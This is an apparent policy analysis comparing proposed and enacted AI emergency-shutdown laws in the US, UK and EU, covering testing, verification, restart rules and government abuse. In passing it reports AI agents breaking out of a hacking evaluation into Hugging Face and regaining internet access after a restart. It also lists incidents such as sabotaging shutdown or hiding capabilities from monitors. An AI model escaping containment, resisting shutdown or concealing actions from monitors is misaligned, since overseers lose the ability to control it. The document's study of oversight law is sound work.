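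The table compares two bills introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, a proposed amendment to a British cyber security bill, and an article of the EU's AI Act.

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (US) | Amendment NC12 (UK) | AI Act, Article 14 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must there be a working stop? | Yes, at large commercial developers | Not expressly | Yes, at data centres and, in a later version, at AI providers | Yes, for high-risk systems |
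| Must anyone test it? | No test or drill required | Not expressly | Regular exercises, with no interval set | Only as part of general testing before sale |
| Who checks? | The Department of Homeland Security, after an order | No duty to verify compliance with an order | Left to later regulations | The provider or an outside assessor, then national authorities |
| Who may order its use? | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of State | The person overseeing the system uses it; authorities can order a withdrawal under other articles |
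| What governs restart? | No rule | Time limits, and criteria stated in the order | A review, an incident report and measures against a repeat | No rule |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, would amend the Homeland Security Act. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the head of CISA, the federal cyber security agency. The bill's printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, although ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* places the bill in the wake of the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The disclosure cannot have shaped this text, but it may have drawn attention to the bill when it was introduced on 23 July.

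The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer the technology to others and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that builds models only for its own use is therefore exempt, however powerful they are. Because computing power tends to get cheaper, a model can fall below the $100 million threshold without becoming less capable. If prices halve, a model that took $150 million of computing power falls to $75 million and is no longer covered. The Secretary must update the definitions every year and could correct this.

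Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to maintain four capabilities:

- stopping inference (the running of the model);
- ending users' access to the system;
- suspending particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shutting the system down.

The list does not include training. Stopping inference would interrupt reinforcement learning, which requires running the model, but it would not clearly halt other kinds of training.

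The Secretary must also consider requiring graduated measures for use when there is a credible risk of an incident. Companies could slow the system down, cut its computing power, disable one of its capabilities, or suspend it. They could also move operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Because the Secretary only has to consider these measures, the final rule might contain none of them.

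An order to use any of these capabilities requires a "covered incident", and the bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
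- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The last kind is very broad. An agent that overwrites a project's history after misreading a request to tidy it up is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Companies must report covered incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, so under a strict reading the agency could receive so many minor reports that its staff become less responsive to them, as nurses do after frequent false alarms.

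The definition also has a gap, because it covers an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test of their hacking skill, so the company could have argued that the break-in was not a covered incident. One could respond that the test legally ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in such an environment, but it does not define "other structured testing". Adding that harm to outside systems always counts would settle the matter.

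### Orders, penalties and a fault nobody has to look for

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The action ordered must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as is practical, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must verify this through an audit, activity data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

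Verification is the bill's best feature. On 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all workloads of the model family involved were down, but six days later it found another checkpoint in service. An inspector with access to the company's systems might have found it sooner.

The bill requires this check only after an order, when the stop has already worked or failed. It requires no periodic tests or drills. The agency must publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down within 180 days, twice the time allowed for the binding rule. The Secretary could include a test in the binding rule, since companies must "maintain" the capability, but the bill does not require it.

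Another provision makes this omission worse. A technical defect that puts a company in breach does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for obvious faults, but the faults that matter most in an emergency stop are hidden, and the 30 days do not begin until somebody finds them. A company that never tests its stop could leave a fault in place for years without breaking the law, while one that tests every month would repeatedly have to meet the deadline. The faulty overfill switch at Buncefield might not have counted as a violation under such a rule. Requiring tests at fixed intervals would remove the advantage of not testing, and the EU already requires trading firms to test their kill functionality every year.

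The penalties are up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI systems. The higher penalty would be more than 14 times that company's daily revenue, but a little over a third of daily revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion a year. A large developer might find it cheaper to pay the penalty for a few days than to lose customers to a competitor, though it would also risk a court order.

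A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary has five days to decide. If the Secretary does not answer, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could keep a dangerous system running by filing one.

The bill sets no time limit on an order, no conditions for restarting and no test of the repaired system. A company could wait indefinitely, or an official under pressure could lift the order before anyone understood the fault. OpenAI's experience shows the danger of a hasty restart. It resumed its evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again within about a day.

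### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day, is a much wider bill on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting for the most advanced AI models. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. It expressly covers models that a developer uses only internally, as well as training, which the Kill Switch Act does not mention. The Kill Switch Act does not make clear whether it covers such internal models, and it could do so only at companies that already sell other large models.

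The government can issue an order only if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of several listed ways, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. This threshold is far higher than the Kill Switch Act's, but the government can act before any harm has happened. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met the threshold unless officials could show that something much worse was about to follow.

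Orders come in two steps, provisional and then final. A provisional order needs only a preliminary basis and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to correct the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a formal finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Each order must name the models, explain where the risk comes from, and state what the developer can do to have the order lifted. By default, an order also covers modified versions of the named models and models trained on them. This would have helped with the derivative models that OpenAI stopped on 25 July.

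These rules handle restart much better than the Kill Switch Act does, because an order lapses unless somebody justifies it again. But no court can block a provisional order before the final one. A developer can ask for an administrative hearing, but the Commerce Department chooses the officer who conducts it. A mistaken order could therefore last 45 days without independent review.

Section 8 does not expressly require developers to build or maintain a working stop, and it does not make anyone responsible for verifying that they have obeyed. Penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, give developers a strong reason to be able to comply. But penalties can only prompt developers to fix weaknesses they know about. Knight Capital had no procedure for disconnecting its router, despite having a strong financial reason to be able to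 do so.

The two bills also conflict. Section 8 would be the government's only power to suspend an advanced model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to Section 8. The Kill Switch Act does not, so if Congress passed both bills as introduced, a developer could challenge a Homeland Security order on this ground. A short amendment would resolve the conflict. One bill would then require a shutdown capability, and the other would govern how long a shutdown could last.

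The Kill Switch Act was still at a very early stage at the beginning of September, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### Amendment NC12 in the Commons and the Lords

The British proposal goes furthest on testing. Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled it as a new clause to a government bill on cyber security. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they run, in an emergency. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems,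 and that this posed a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life.

Regulations creating this power would have to require data centre operators to have the technical equipment to carry out a shutdown and a secure channel for receiving the order, and to hold regular emergency exercises. Before a data centre could resume work, its operator would have to go through a review that included an incident report and measures to prevent a repeat.

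The exercises must ensure that an order "can be received safely and implemented". This covers every step from the minister's message to the machines stopping, which is more than many shutdown tests cover. A data centre with excellent switches could still fail to shut down if nobody answers its emergency telephone. But the amendment does not say how often exercises must take place, who judges them or what happens after a failure. Regulations could fill these gaps, or they could allow an annual tabletop discussion to count as an exercise.

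Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that eleven MPs from several parties and the campaign group ControlAI supported the proposal. The Commons debated the bill on 16 June 2026. It voted down three other amendments and passed the bill without a division, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). NC12 never came to a vote, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it.

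In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The revision extends the duties to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale and adds prison terms of up to two years. Sobel's text covered only AI systems made available to many people in the UK or to essential services, so it might not have covered a research model that escaped during internal testing, as OpenAI's did. The Lords version also covers emergencies caused by any AI system operating from a data centre, though the minister might have to close the whole data centre to stop an internal model.

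The Lords version introduced a drafting error. In Sobel's text, operators must receive written notice and be told of their right to go to the High Court when the government uses its enforcement powers, such as closing premises. The Lords version inserts the prison terms before those powers and renumbers the powers, but the safeguard still refers to the old number. Read literally, the safeguard now applies to the criminal penalties. Even in Sobel's text, the right to go to the High Court does not expressly cover the shutdown order itself, although operators could presumably still seek ordinary judicial review.

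The government rejected the proposal on 11 September, ten days after Clement-Jones argued for it in the Lords. Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) notes that the rejection made the amendment less likely to become law but did not end its passage through Parliament. Sobel was planning a separate AI Security Bill to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

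On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticizes what is apparently the same clause for giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspections could reveal a shutdown mechanism that doesn't work, which no British rule would otherwise require anyone to check for, but they would not replace a power to act during an emergency.

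### The "stop" button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe-state requirement allows for cases where an abrupt halt would be dangerous, as ISO's rules for machines do. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The measures must be proportionate, so software that ranks job applicants can have a simpler stop than software that controls a machine.

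High-risk systems are either systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the operation of critical infrastructure, or AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery and medical devices. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the obligations, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for the products. Article 14 was therefore law in December 2026, but no provider had to comply with it yet.

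Being powerful does not by itself make a model high-risk, so a general coding agent would usually fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. Article 14 would therefore not have applied to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

Providers must test high-risk systems before selling them, and for most of the listed uses they assess their own compliance. The Act requires them to keep monitoring a system after sale but does not require periodic tests of its stop function. These rules may be adequate for software whose operator uses the stop often, but they are weak for a stop that goes unused for years while the provider updates the rest of the system.

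### Should a government be able to order a shutdown?

Supporters of a legal power to order an emergency AI shutdown argue that it would be fast and democratically accountable. Clement-Jones said the British government has no clear power of this kind, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). Without one, ministers could only ask a company to stop its system. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues that a country is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on threats in its own territory.

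The argument that a minister could stop an AI system quickly is weaker than it looks. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders had direct access to the systems and still took more than five and a half hours to get from an alert to the first halts. A minister would have to hear about the incident and consult other officials before ordering the same responders to act. Critics of the British proposal also pointed out that some attacks by AI agents came to light only months later, when they were largely over. A late stop can still prevent the next attack.

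The power is more useful when a company knows about the danger but does not want to lose revenue by acting, especially if much of the harm would fall on others. An order removes the company's fear that competitors will profit from its caution, at least if the government treats them all alike.

Accountability is another argument for letting the government decide on a shutdown, because a company that decides privately whether to stop its own system may owe the public no explanation. The proposals differ in the accountability they provide. Under NC12, the Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline, and it exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws.

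The British government's main objection was that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". It said that blocking models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes a blunter version, that superintelligent systems created in the United States would overwhelm the country anyway. This is a good argument against relying on a national switch, but it doesn't apply to the case NC12 was written for, a dangerous system running in a British data centre. According to Arab48, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks having kill switches is better than having none, but wants British politicians to concentrate on persuading the United States to slow down AI development.

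Errors are a more serious objection, because an order can do great harm when there was no danger. Suppose that shutting down a widely used model for a day costs its users $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the danger is real. An official who can only choose between shutdown and waiting should order the shutdown once the chance of real danger exceeds 5%. Now add the option of slowing the system down, at a cost of $5 million, and assume that this prevents 60% of the harm. With p as the chance that the danger is real, the net benefits in millions of dollars are

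shutdown: 1,000p − 50

slowing down: 600p − 5.

Slowing the system down is better than waiting once p exceeds about 0.8%, and a full shutdown becomes the best choice only above about 11%. Graduated measures therefore let a government act earlier and do less damage when it is wrong. The assumed 60% is optimistic for some dangers, because an agent that needs only one stolen password can do nearly as much harm slowly as quickly.

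Disruption is hardest to limit when the order covers a whole data centre. In the Commons debate, Sobel quoted the government's view that data centres underpin almost all economic activity. Closing one to stop a single model could also shut down hospital or bank systems in the same building. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rule. NC12 has no such requirement, although the High Court could award compensation when it reviews the enforcement powers. Under either proposal, officials would need to know in advance which services depend on which systems, and emergency exercises are a good time to find out.

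A government could also abuse the power. The capabilities in the Kill Switch Act include suspending accounts or users that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the law or merely the system's terms of service, and an emergency order may include this measure. The order must be proportionate and follow a covered incident, but the definition of an incident is so broad that these limits may not restrain a determined official. Such an official could cut off a newspaper or a political opponent and leave the courts to rule on it afterward.

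Foreign customers have even less protection. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told MPs that the US government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). She was arguing against dependence on foreign technology, not against NC12, but her example shows that governments already use access to AI as a policy tool. In a Proton survey cited by ITPro, 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. Proton sells European alternatives to American services, so it benefits from that worry.

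Better drafting could reduce the risks of error and abuse. An order should expire unless the government renews it and gives its reasons, as under the FRONTIER Act. The company should also be able to go to court immediately, as the Kill Switch Act appears to allow. Neither safeguard requires suspending the order while the court decides.

Most of these objections concern the power to order a shutdown and barely apply to a requirement that developers have a working shutdown mechanism. A shutdown drill can be scheduled in advance and limited to part of a system, with backups ready, and it doesn't give any official control over anyone's account. A legislature that doesn't trust its government with a kill switch could still require developers to test their own and let an independent inspector watch.
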